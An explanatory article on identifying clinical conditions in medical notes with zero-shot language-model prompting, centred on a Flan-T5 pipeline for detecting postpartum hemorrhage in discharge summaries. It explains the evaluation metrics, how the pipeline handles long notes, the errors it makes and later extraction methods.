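# Identifying clinical conditions in medical notes with language models and no labeled training data: reliability and metrics

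## Clinical phenotyping, language models and postpartum hemorrhage

Clinical phenotyping means using health records to decide which patients have a given condition or characteristic. The question is usually yes or no, such as whether a woman bled dangerously after giving birth or whether a man has type 2 diabetes. A patient's own doctors mostly know the answer already, but researchers and hospital managers, who may need it for a hundred thousand patients, must get it from what the doctors recorded.

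Epidemiologists use phenotyping to assemble cohorts, which are groups of patients to follow or compare. Hospitals use it to count complications and report the count as a measure of quality. Clinical trial teams use it to find people who meet the entry criteria, and geneticists use it to find cases and controls before looking for DNA variants that differ between them. Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *SHREC*, a framework for phenotyping with language models, call phenotyping fundamental to observational studies, large trials and quality improvement. They also describe how much manual work it still takes. To define long COVID from symptoms, experts first had to review 6,569 kinds of record entry and decide which were relevant to 151 symptoms. A hospital that organizes its records differently would have to repeat much of that work.

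Electronic health records contain structured data and free text. Structured data, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results and age, sit in fixed fields, so a computer can count them directly. Free text is everything clinicians write in sentences or fragments, including the discharge summary, a note written at the end of a hospital stay to describe what happened.

Some facts appear only in the structured data or only in the notes. In *Zero-shot interpretable phenotyping of postpartum hemorrhage using large language models*, Alsentzer, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) worked with 271,081 discharge summaries of 131,284 women who gave birth at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts between 1998 and 2015. The historical records had no easily retrievable list of the drugs each woman received, so they could identify a drug given to stop bleeding only if the summary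 mentioned it. They also took the volume of blood lost from the text of the summaries.

### The older methods

Clinicians can determine whether a patient had a condition by reading the chart. *The Effectiveness of Multitask Learning for Phenotyping with Electronic Health Records Data* calls this manual chart review the gold standard, but also time-consuming and expensive. A single patient may have hundreds of notes. *The Biobank Portal for Partners Personalized Medicine*, which describes one hospital network's research database, reports that chart review delayed the work more than any other step.

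The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) assigns a code to every diagnosis, and hospitals attach these codes to each stay largely in order to be paid. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* recounts how the first electronic phenotyping grew out of this billing data after the US Medicare program required machine-readable codes. In the ICD's ninth revision, which American hospitals used until 2015, codes beginning 666.1 cover hemorrhage from a uterus that fails to contract, and codes beginning 666.0 cover hemorrhage with a retained placenta. A researcher can list the relevant codes and select every delivery that has one. This takes very little effort and works on millions of records. But coders assign codes for billing, the codes don't record the volume of blood lost, and the search misses any complication that nobody coded. Studies have found that codes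 undercount postpartum hemorrhage.

Researchers often make the definition of a condition stricter by combining fields, for example by requiring a diabetes code, a prescription for a diabetes drug and a high blood sugar result. Someone must write the rule, translate it into queries for each hospital's database, and have experts check the results, a process that *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* describes as labor-intensive. Rules over structured fields also cannot recover facts recorded only in the text of notes.

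A regular expression is a hand-written text pattern for searching the sentences in medical notes. For example, a pattern might match the letters EBL (estimated blood loss), then perhaps a colon or a space, then a number. It finds "EBL 700 cc" in every note that contains it, almost instantly, but misses "lost approx. 700 cc" and the typing error "ELB 700". A pattern for "postpartum hemorrhage" also matches "no postpartum hemorrhage". *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* attributes the failure of simple searches in clinical text to spelling mistakes, synonyms and ambiguous terms. Researchers have responded with longer patterns and with medical dictionaries, which group the many names of one condition under a single heading. Anyone can see which words triggered a match, but these methods still tend to miss cases that a clinician phrased in a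 way the pattern's writer did not foresee.

Search patterns are still used. To find the summaries that described a delivery, Alsentzer and colleagues compared a list of search terms (including "labor", "l&d" and "c-section") with billing codes and a language model on 100 random notes. The language model scored best overall, but they chose the search terms because these had missed none of the delivery notes in the sample. They accepted that some notes from admissions shortly before or after a birth might be included.

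Supervised machine learning replaces hand-written patterns with patterns learned from examples. Clinicians label hundreds or thousands of notes as positive or negative, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Models trained this way handle varied wording better than hand-written patterns do, but clinicians must label notes again for every new condition. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* reports that even in large national consortia, most expert-validated samples held only 100 to 300 patients, which is few even for simple algorithms. The shortage of examples is worse for rare complications. If three deliveries in a hundred end in hemorrhage, a random sample of 300 contains about nine cases.

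### Language models and zero-shot prompting

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) recounts how such models in the 1990s estimated the probability of the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occurred in a large body of text. Today's models are neural networks that work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Blood" is typically one token, while "methylergonovine", a drug that makes the uterus contract, is split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, producing the answer one token at a time.

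Developers train most of these models to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of ordinary text, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. But until a few years ago, anyone who wanted such a model to sort medical notes then had to fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labeled examples of that one task.

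Prompting removes the need for labeled training data. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, in this case a plain-language instruction followed by the note. To look for one drug, Alsentzer and colleagues instructed the model to answer yes or no, asked "Does the following discharge summary mention the drug methergine (methylergonovine)?", and then included the summary. The text the model generates next is its answer. The model itself doesn't change, so a user can look for a different drug by changing the question. A prompt with instructions but no labeled examples of the task is called zero-shot, and one with a handful of worked examples is called few-shot.

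Alsentzer and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, a model that Google released openly and had trained further on a wide range of written instructions so that it would follow new ones. It is small by present standards and ran on a single graphics card, so a hospital can keep its patients' notes behind its own firewall. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. They gave Flan-T5 at most 512 tokens at a time. The average summary was 808 words, so they had to split the longer notes into pieces.

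Zero-shot phenotyping still requires labeled notes. The team annotated 50 summaries to choose among prompt wordings and another 1,175 to measure the model's performance. That is more labeled notes than most of the expert-validated samples that consortia had built for supervised learning. The method removes the need for a training set, but it saves labeling work only when it is extended to a second condition or hospital and researchers accept a smaller test set there.

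The wider evidence for prompting is also limited. Sakai and Lam reviewed 65 studies of language models that classify health care text and found that the models consistently outperformed traditional machine learning. But 35 of the studies used fine-tuning and only 17 used prompts, and the review counts older pretrained models such as BERT, which are usually fine-tuned, as large language models. A good part of the reported advantage therefore comes from models trained on labeled data.

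### Postpartum hemorrhage

Postpartum hemorrhage is excessive bleeding after childbirth. It affects an estimated 27 million women a year and kills about 43,000 of them. Older estimates are higher. *FIGO recommendations on objective measurement of blood loss after birth* (Begum, Nieto-Calvache and colleagues, 2025), written for the international federation of obstetricians, puts the toll at approximately 70,000, or a fifth of all maternal deaths. Women who survive may have lasting damage. *Practice Bulletin No. 183* (2017), guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), lists shock, kidney failure, severe lung injury, loss of fertility and destruction of the pituitary gland.

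After the baby and placenta are out, the uterus has to contract firmly to squeeze shut the blood vessels where the placenta was attached. Most hemorrhages begin within the next hour or two. The World Health Organization's *Consolidated guidelines for the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of postpartum haemorrhage* (2025) sorts the causes into four groups: tone, trauma, tissue and thrombin. Tone refers to uterine atony, in which the uterus stays slack. Trauma covers tears of the birth canal, rupture of the uterus and surgical injury. Tissue means that some of the placenta has stayed behind, or has grown into the wall of the uterus and will not come away. Thrombin, a clotting protein, stands for blood that fails to clot. A woman can have several of these at once.

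Atony, the failure of the uterus to contract after birth, is the most common cause of postpartum hemorrhage. In *Incidence of immediate postpartum hemorrhages in French maternity units*, a prospective study of 182 units in 2011, it accounted for 57.7 percent of hemorrhages after vaginal birth and 66.3 percent after cesarean. Treatment depends on the cause. Doctors treat atony with drugs that make the uterus contract, remove retained tissue by hand or by scraping, stitch tears, and transfuse platelets or plasma when the blood does not clot. Discharge summaries describe each of these treatments in different terms, which helps anyone trying to work out the cause afterwards.

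The threshold for excessive bleeding is a convention that has changed over time. In 1990 WHO set it at any loss above 500 mL, according to *Management of Postpartum Hemorrhage in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. A widely used older rule set it at 500 mL for vaginal birth and 1,000 mL for cesarean birth, and the Mass General Brigham hospitals followed this rule during the years that Alsentzer and colleagues studied. ACOG then adopted a single threshold of 1,000 mL for all births, or any loss with signs of hypovolemia (too little blood in circulation). Sources date this change differently. White, Fin and colleagues (2025) give 2014 in *Defining Postpartum Hemorrhage in Vaginal Deliveries Based on Quantitative Blood Loss*, the bulletin with the definition is from October 2017, and Alsentzer and colleagues give 2018.

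By contrast, WHO's current definition, introduced in 2025, applies to every birth. It is met when, within 24 hours, measured blood loss reaches either 500 mL or 300 mL with one abnormal sign, whichever comes first. The signs are a pulse above 100, a systolic blood pressure below 100 mmHg, a diastolic pressure below 60 mmHg, or a pulse rate higher than the systolic pressure.

| Definition | Vaginal birth | Cesarean birth |
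|---|---|---|
| Older rule | over 500 mL | over 1,000 mL |
| ACOG | 1,000 mL or more, or signs of hypovolemia | the same |
| WHO, 2025 | 500 mL or more, or 300 mL or more with an abnormal sign | the same |

A woman who loses 700 mL of blood during a vaginal birth but stays stable has had a hemorrhage under the older rule and WHO's definition, but not under ACOG's. If she had a cesarean, only WHO's definition would count her. Two hospitals with identical patients and accurate records can therefore report quite different rates if they use different definitions.

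The definitions have different purposes. WHO describes its own as a therapeutic definition, which staff use to decide when to start treatment. It is based on data from more than 300,000 women in 23 countries. The guideline group accepted some unnecessary treatment to miss fewer women in danger, since the first treatments carry little risk. A researcher classifying old records isn't making treatment decisions and may reasonably want a stricter definition.

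Even when a language model copies the blood volume from a discharge summary correctly, that figure is often a visual estimate, whereas WHO's thresholds presuppose objective measurement, for example with a calibrated drape that collects the blood. Hancock, Weeks and Lavender (2015), in *Is accurate and reliable blood loss estimation the 'crucial step'*, reviewed 36 studies of how clinicians judge blood loss. In four of them, visual estimates were 46 to 75 percent below the laboratory value. In a simulation, 60 percent of the midwives and obstetricians said they used gut feeling, and 68 percent had deliberately raised their figures because they knew that people tend to underestimate. The nursing leadership organization AONL, in *Study finds postpartum hemorrhage rates likely underreported*, describes a meta-analysis of 81 studies in which 12.6 percent of vaginal births involved a hemorrhage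 when staff measured the blood, compared with 3.9 percent when they judged it subjectively.

### Measuring right and wrong answers

A method that answers yes or no can flag a patient who did not have the condition or miss one who did. To count these errors, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, usually a clinician's chart review. Each note then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. The example here uses 1,000 invented notes, of which 100 describe a hemorrhage.

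| | Hemorrhage | No hemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 80 true positives | 40 false positives | 120 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 860 of 900, or 0.96. Each uses only one column of the table, either the patients who have the condition or those who don't.

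The rows give the measures that matter to someone using the model's output. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged notes that are true cases, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. A third of the model's flags are wrong despite its high specificity, because a small error rate across 900 non-cases still produces 40 false positives. PPV falls further as prevalence, the share of all notes that are true cases (here 10 percent), decreases. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged notes that are truly non-cases, here 860 of 880, or 0.98.

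Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 940 of 1,000, or 0.94. It is close to useless for rare conditions, because a program that never flagged anybody would score 0.90 on these notes and find no hemorrhages.

The F1 score avoids this by leaving the true negatives out. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

For the invented notes, F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a program cannot score well by doing well on only one. If it flagged all 1,000 notes, its sensitivity would be 1.0 and its PPV 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. F1 weights sensitivity and PPV equally, which exactly suits few real purposes.

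Authors sometimes report a macro F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 for cases and the F1 for non-cases, computed with "no hemorrhage" as the condition to find. On the same 1,000 answers, the macro F1 is 0.85, while the binary F1, which is the F1 for cases alone, is 0.73. Alsentzer and colleagues use the binary F1 for medical facts and the macro F1 for classifying delivery notes, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

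The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies to models that give each patient a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For a model that answers only yes or no, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.88 here. Like both of them, it does not measure the share of flags that are false, which is a third here.

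## How a language model finds a clinical concept in a note

To identify postpartum hemorrhage, Alsentzer and colleagues had Flan-T5 search each discharge summary for 24 concepts, one at a time. Each concept was a single fact, such as a drug given or the volume of blood lost. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then made the diagnosis by comparing the blood loss with the threshold for the type of delivery. If the model misses the blood loss or copies the wrong number, the rule can give the wrong diagnosis.

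### Choosing the notes and writing the prompts

The hospitals' database held 503,991 discharge summaries for the women in the study, some from admissions other than the delivery. The search terms for delivery notes reduced these to 271,081. The scores Alsentzer and colleagues published for their 100-note comparison imply that 72 of the notes described a delivery. The search terms found all 72 but also included 10 of the other 28. Flan-T5 missed one delivery note and included four of the 28. Billing codes dated the same day as the note found only 34 of the 72, and widening the window to 14 days raised this to 70. At this stage a missed note is the worse mistake, because no later step can recover it.

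The 24 concepts came from a literature review and discussion with physicians. They are three drugs that make the uterus contract, four kinds of transfusion, ten diagnoses and complications, cesarean delivery, estimated blood loss and five procedures. One of the procedures is the Bakri balloon, which a doctor inflates inside the uterus to stop bleeding.

For 23 of the concepts, the prompt is a yes/no question. To find an explicit diagnosis, for example, the team asked, "Does the following discharge summary mention postpartum hemorrhage (PPH) during the current delivery?" The last four words are meant to exclude hemorrhages after earlier births, which a summary may also record. For blood loss the team needed a number, so they began the prompt with "Extract the estimated blood loss (EBL)" and told the model to respond "unanswerable" if it couldn't find one.

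Some concepts needed several prompts. In placenta accreta spectrum, the placenta grows into the wall of the uterus, and doctors call the increasing depths accreta, increta and percreta. The team asked about each term separately and counted the concept as present if any answer was yes. They also used several prompts for misoprostol, because doctors give it both to start labor and to stop bleeding after delivery, and only the second use counts.

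The model's prompt was sometimes looser than the definition given to the human annotators. Annotators marked methylergonovine only when a doctor had given it for poor uterine tone, while the model had only to check whether the summary mentioned the drug. The difference had little effect for methylergonovine, as only about 4 of the model's 103 positive answers were wrong.

### Long notes and the any-chunk rule

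The average summary is roughly 1,100 tokens long, too many for Flan-T5 to process at once. The team split each summary into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and put the question before every chunk. They report a "stride" of 128, which can mean either the overlap between chunks or the distance from the start of one chunk to the start of the next. An average summary therefore made three chunks under the first meaning or about six under the second. Even with three chunks each, asking 24 questions of 271,081 summaries takes roughly 20 million runs of the model. The team's graphics card processed them in batches of 48.

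The software always chose the most probable next token, so the same chunk gives the same answer each time. It generated at most five tokens, which is enough for a short answer such as "yes" or "700 cc" but not for an explanation.

To get one answer per note, the team counted a concept as present if any chunk produced a yes. This makes sense for a drug that appears in a single sentence, because every other chunk ought to produce a no. But each extra chunk is also another chance of a false yes. If the model wrongly says yes to a fraction f of chunks that don't contain the concept, and its errors are independent, then the share of notes without the concept that it wrongly flags is

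1 − (1 − f)^k

where k is the number of answers per note. Suppose that f is 1 percent, that 50 of 1,000 notes mention a drug, and that the model finds 45 of them.

| Answers per note | Share of the other notes wrongly flagged | False positives among 950 notes | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 28 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 56 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 82 | 0.35 |

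The last row corresponds to a concept like placenta accreta spectrum, with three questions for each of three chunks. Real errors are not independent, since one confusing sentence can appear in two overlapping chunks, so the true inflation is smaller. Flan-T5's error rate per chunk must also have been well below 1 percent. Its specificity for placenta accreta spectrum was 0.987 per note, which would require nine independent answers to each be right about 99.85 percent of the time. Still, the rule is more likely to falsely flag long notes. A summary of 2,600 words, about two standard deviations above the mean, is split into at least nine chunks, and summaries that long probably describe the more complicated stays.

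For blood loss, the team pooled what the model extracted from all the chunks. When a chunk didn't mention blood loss, the model sometimes copied unrelated text instead of answering "unanswerable", so a script kept only the numbers. The script counted repeats of the same value as one mention. It also treated any single digit as liters and converted it to milliliters. That is right for "EBL 1 L", but if the model copied the 2 from "2nd degree laceration", the script would record a blood loss of 2,000 mL.

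### What "no annotated training data" means

Alsentzer and colleagues present the method as needing no manually annotated training data. They did not use labeled notes to update the model's parameters, but they did set aside 50 labeled summaries to choose prompts. For each concept, they wrote one to five prompts and kept the one with the best F1 score on those summaries.

They also used the 50 summaries to choose the size of the model. Flan-T5 comes in five sizes, and the F1 score for detecting mentions of postpartum hemorrhage rose from 0.20 with the smallest to 0.86 with the largest, Flan-T5-XXL. Six of the 50 notes mentioned a hemorrhage. The two largest models both found all six, but the largest had two false positives and the second largest had ten. That difference is large enough to choose a model, but 50 notes are too few to choose the wording of a prompt about a rare event. At the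 rates in the test set, they would contain about 18 lacerations, two uses of the drug carboprost and probably no uterine rupture, so the wording for the rarest concepts must have been chosen mostly by judgment.

None of the 1,175 test summaries came from a patient in the group of 50, so the scores fairly measure performance on new notes of the same kind. All the test notes had a billing code for postpartum hemorrhage, so the concepts are more common in them than in ordinary delivery notes.

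### Results for individual concepts

Flan-T5 reached an F1 score of at least 0.75 on 21 of the 23 yes/no concepts, and above 0.9 on 12. For comparison, the team also wrote a regular expression for each concept, since search patterns don't need training data either. The table shows some of the results.

| Concept | Notes containing it, of 1,175 | Flan-T5 sensitivity | Flan-T5 PPV | Flan-T5 F1 | Regular expression F1 |
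|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laceration (tear) | 421 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| Cesarean delivery | 470 | 0.983 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.930 |
| Carboprost (drug) | 49 | 0.898 | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.990 |
| Uterine atony | 107 | 0.850 | 0.989 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Retained placental tissue | 102 | 0.892 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.742 |
| Direct mention of hemorrhage | 362 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.897 | 0.831 |
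| Placental abruption | 47 | 0.915 | 0.860 | 0.887 | 0.478 |
| Coagulation disorders | 44 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.508 |
| Manual extraction of placenta | 110 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.469 |
| Uterine rupture | 5 | 1.000 | 0.357 | 0.526 | 0.833 |

Rows based on more positive notes are more reliable. For laceration, the model found about 411 of 421 cases with three false positives. For uterine rupture, it found all five cases, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 48 percent. The PPV for uterine rupture is low because the model also produced nine false positives.

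Blood loss was harder than most of the yes/no questions. Sensitivity was 0.745 and PPV 0.905, so the model missed about a quarter of the recorded values, and nearly one in ten of the values it returned was wrong. The paper also reports a note-level accuracy of 95.1 percent, but this is high partly because only 212 of the 1,175 notes contained a blood loss value. A program that never returned a value would have scored 82 percent.

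### Where the model beat search patterns

Flan-T5 had a higher F1 score than the regular expressions on 18 of the 23 yes/no concepts. The difference was statistically significant in the model's favor on nine, by a test that counts only the notes on which the two methods disagree. The regular expressions scored higher on carboprost, uterine atony, uterine rupture and two blood products, fresh frozen plasma and cryoprecipitate. Most of these have one or two standard names, so a pattern that lists those names misses few mentions.

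The model's advantage was largest where doctors write the same thing in many ways. A coagulation disorder may appear as "DIC", "thrombocytopenia", "HELLP" or "oozing from all sites". The regular expression found about 16 of the 44 notes with such a disorder, while Flan-T5 found 35 and had only one more false positive. For placental abruption, in which the placenta comes away before the birth, the regular expression found 16 of 47 cases and the model found 43.

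Context helped Flan-T5 avoid false positives when identifying notes in which doctors had used misoprostol against bleeding. The regular expression found 110 of the 112 such notes but also wrongly flagged about 30 others. Some of these presumably record the drug's use to start labor, which a search for its name can't distinguish from its use against bleeding. Flan-T5 found 105 of the 112 and wrongly flagged only ten.

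The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, so it can hide which kind of error a method tends to make. For manual extraction of the placenta (removal by a doctor's hand), the regular expression found only 34 of 110 cases but raised one false alarm, while Flan-T5 found 86 and raised 30 false alarms. A researcher estimating how common the procedure is would prefer Flan-T5, but one who needs a small group of patients who definitely had it would prefer the regular expression.

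The comparison also depends on how much work goes into the patterns. A regular expression that misses two thirds of abruptions could probably be improved in an afternoon, and the team describes its patterns as a baseline built with minimal data. The caption for the regular-expression scores gives 1,075 notes, but the scores are only consistent with 1,175, so both methods seem to have been tested on the same notes.

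### The errors

Most false positives came from words with two meanings or from closely related concepts. The model had the whole sentence as input, but in most of the notes it wrongly flagged for uterine rupture, "rupture" referred to the membranes around the baby, which break in every normal labor. The regular expression had only two false positives for this concept, presumably because its pattern included "uterine".

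Flan-T5 also confused manual extraction of the placenta with dilation and curettage (D&C), in which a doctor scrapes out retained tissue. Manual extraction often precedes D&C, so notes about the two procedures tend to be similar. Uterine rupture had the lowest PPV, followed by hemorrhage due to surgical injury (20 true positives and 19 false positives) and platelet transfusion (29 and 16). The platelet errors may have a similar cause, since any summary that reports a blood count is likely to mention platelets.

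The false negatives mostly involved odd abbreviations or several misspellings together. One note contained "500ccf/b d&c for retained POC", meaning that the woman lost 500 cc of blood and then had a D&C for retained products of conception. Flan-T5 identified the retained tissue but missed both the D&C and the 500 cc blood loss. The writer had left out the space between "cc" and "f/b" ("followed by"). Single misspellings and common abbreviations caused much less trouble.

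Newer pipelines still misread concepts. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a paper on lymphedema (swelling caused by poor lymph drainage), reports that the model misjudged what counted as a compressive wrap, surgery or trauma when given zero-shot prompts. The team had to reword those prompts or add examples.

### Long inputs and filtered inputs

Context windows are much larger now than in Flan-T5's time. In *Bridging the Domain Divide* (Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton, 2026), open models with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens sorted the lines of obstetric notes into sections, and every note fit whole into the window. A note that fits into one window needs only one answer per question, so false positives no longer multiply across chunks. For records that are still too long, *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* describes a method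 in which the model first extracts the relevant facts from every chunk, then answers a final prompt with a single yes or no based on the collected facts.

A language model can answer more accurately from excerpts of a note than from the whole note, even when the whole note fits in its window. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, compared six models on full notes and on excerpts, which they made by searching each note for terms related to the concept and keeping 150 words on either side. GPT-4, whose window could hold many notes at once, had an average F1 of 0.97 on the excerpts and 0.90 on the full notes. Flan-T5-XXL scored 0.91 and 0.88. Across the models, the excerpts averaged about 1,100 tokens per note, compared with 6,100 for the full text. Lopez and colleagues chose their test notes partly by searching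 for relevant terms, which may favor a method that begins with a similar search. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on separate sections of each report, to keep its input short and relevant.

Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PrecLLM*, went further and filtered the notes before passing them to a much smaller model. The filter is either a regular expression or a search for sentences with similar meaning. The regular expression keeps each sentence containing a keyword, plus the sentences immediately before and after. A model of about 7 billion parameters then labels each segment "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The pipeline discards the unknowns and takes a majority vote among the rest. It labels a patient "Undecided" if the vote is tied or every segment is unknown, and "No Notes Found" if the patient's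 notes contain no relevant text.

Keyword filtering greatly improved detection by small models. On a 1 percent sample of patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, Gemma-7B found 7 percent of patients with metastasis (cancer that has spread) from the raw notes and 85 percent with the filter. A 70-billion-parameter model found 82 percent without the filter. On the full database of 145,914 patients, zero-shot prompting with the filter reached a sensitivity of 87 percent, compared with 23 percent for the best model that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on a limited number of labeled examples.

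The 85 percent sensitivity excludes patients for whom the filter found no text. When Qu and colleagues counted those patients as missed, sensitivity fell to 73 percent. Filtering with search patterns keeps their old weakness, because the model can't recover a sentence that the filter has removed. The reference standard was billing codes, so if the model finds a metastasis that a doctor described but nobody coded, it counts as a false positive.

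Majority voting produces fewer false positives than the any-chunk rule but can miss a condition mentioned only once. With three independent segments and a 1 percent error rate on each, majority voting would wrongly flag 0.03 percent of patients, compared with 3 percent under the any-chunk rule. Voting suits metastasis because doctors mention it repeatedly. A single dose of carboprost may appear in only one sentence, and the segment containing it will be outvoted if the model answers "No" instead of "Unknown" for the others.

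*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a different safeguard, used when identifying side effects of a drug for a rare neurological disorder. Two models classify each note, and it counts as positive only if both label it positive. If each model had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 3 percent, and their errors were independent, the pair would have a sensitivity of 0.81 and a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

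### Fixed formats, quotations and a third answer

Many newer pipelines ask for all the concepts in one prompt, so the model processes each note only once. The prompt in *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) lists 132 items and requires the answer as a single JSON object, a set of named fields and values that other software can load directly. A program can then check that every field is present and every value permitted. This check is necessary because models don't reliably keep to a list. In the test by Karacan and colleagues, models gave between 0.09 percent and 17.6 percent of lines in obstetric notes a section label that wasn't permitted, depending on the model.

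Alsentzer and colleagues could see that Flan-T5 had answered yes, but not which sentence had led to the answer. Later pipelines often require the model to copy out its evidence. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a supporting snippet with each pain score and for "Not documented" where a score was missing or ambiguous. Its answers matched the human reviewers' on 72 of 78 scores, with no invented values, though the study had only 26 patients.

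A quotation makes an error easier to catch. If Flan-T5 had quoted "rupture of membranes" as evidence of uterine rupture, any obstetrician would have seen the mistake. Software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the note, but deciding whether they support the answer takes judgment. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps clinicians make that judgment. The model returned each value with a quotation and the number of the note, and a clinician could click to see the passage highlighted. The model alone matched the reference standard on 69 percent of values, and in 1.2 percent of cases it supplied a value where the reference had none. Clinicians who reviewed and corrected its output were right on 89 percent, compared with 68 percent when they searched the charts themselves.

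A yes/no prompt also gives the same answer, "no", for a note that rules a condition out and a note that doesn't mention it. Many pipelines therefore offer a third answer, such as "unknown" or "not documented", but it is hard to apply consistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran three differently worded prompts for the same 17 yes/no/not-documented questions on discharge summaries. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6 percent were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9 percent were between "yes" and "no". Merging the two negative answers raised Cohen's kappa between prompts (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger of two models. Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. But someone who only wants to find the positive notes loses nothing by merging the two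 negative answers, and gets a more stable result.

### Small models inside the hospital

Running the model on the hospital's own computers has become common. Alsentzer and colleagues did so for privacy and cost reasons. Everything in PrecLLM except the 70-billion-parameter model ran on one high-end consumer graphics card. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) describes extraction from endometriosis ultrasound reports entirely offline, with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a personal computer. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) teaches clinicians working with mental health notes to do zero-shot extraction with locally run open models.

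Obstetric work on blood loss has moved partly away from zero-shot prompting. In *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*, Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025) extracted blood loss for nearly 20,000 deliveries in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They used regular expressions for notes that followed a template. They also fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on deliveries whose structured charts already gave an unambiguous figure, so no one had to annotate notes for training. The model's extractions matched those of human reviewers in 250 validation notes. For other facts, such as a previous cesarean, they trained a small model on the outputs of one with 70 billion parameters, partly to improve its answers when a note did not contain the information.

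## How extracted concepts become a diagnosis

For each discharge summary, Flan-T5 outputs 23 yes/no answers, one of which gives the delivery type, and a blood volume if it finds one. Alsentzer and colleagues turn these into a diagnosis with a few lines of ordinary code, a method they call extract-then-phenotype. In direct classification, the model diagnoses directly from the notes, so the definition it applies is written down only if the prompt includes it.

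One of the 24 questions is close to direct classification, because it asks whether the summary mentions postpartum hemorrhage. Among the 2,270 deliveries that the blood-loss rule identified, the model found a mention in only 915, or 40 percent. It found 88 percent of the mentions in the test notes, so most of the other summaries probably contain none. For example, a doctor who writes "EBL 700 cc" after a vaginal birth has recorded a hemorrhage by the older definition without using the term.

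### The hemorrhage rule

For each note, the software does the following:

1. It takes every number that the model extracted as estimated blood loss, from all the chunks, and treats a single digit as liters.
2. It keeps each distinct value once and adds the values together.
3. It flags the note if the sum is more than 500 mL and the model's answer indicates a vaginal delivery, or more than 1,000 mL and the answer indicates a cesarean.

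Adding the blood loss figures makes sense because a woman may bleed at the birth and again during a later procedure, with a separate figure for each. Equal figures count once because doctors repeat them and because the same sentence can fall into two overlapping chunks. Either step can produce a wrong total, as two invented notes show.

Note A reads: "Vaginal delivery, EBL 300 cc. Further bleeding on the ward, total EBL 450 cc." Note B reads: "Cesarean delivery, EBL 600 cc. Returned to operating room for bleeding, EBL 600 cc."

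| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Values extracted | 300, 450 | 600, 600 |
| Sum under the rule | 750 mL | 600 mL |
| Threshold | 500 mL | 1,000 mL |
| Rule's result | Hemorrhage | No hemorrhage |
| Actual loss | 450 mL | 1,200 mL |
| Correct answer | No hemorrhage | Hemorrhage |

In both notes the model copied every number correctly, and the error came from the arithmetic. Using the largest value instead of the sum would fix note A. But for a woman who lost 400 mL at the birth and 250 mL during a curettage, the calculated loss would then drop from 650 mL to 400 mL, and the rule would miss her. A human reader can tell from the word "total" not to add the numbers, but the script keeps only the numbers. A prompt could ask for the total loss instead, but then the model would do the addition and nobody could check it from the stored values.

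The published rule also leaves some cases unresolved. It covers single digits but not "1.5 L". If the software removes duplicates before it converts liters, it counts a loss recorded as both "1 L" and "1000 cc" twice, for a total of 2,000 mL.

A wrong delivery type changes the diagnosis only when the sum is above 500 mL but no higher than 1,000 mL. In that range, the rule falsely flags a cesarean mistaken for a vaginal birth and misses a vaginal birth mistaken for a cesarean. The model got the delivery type wrong in only about 29 of the 1,175 test notes, so this should be a minor source of error.

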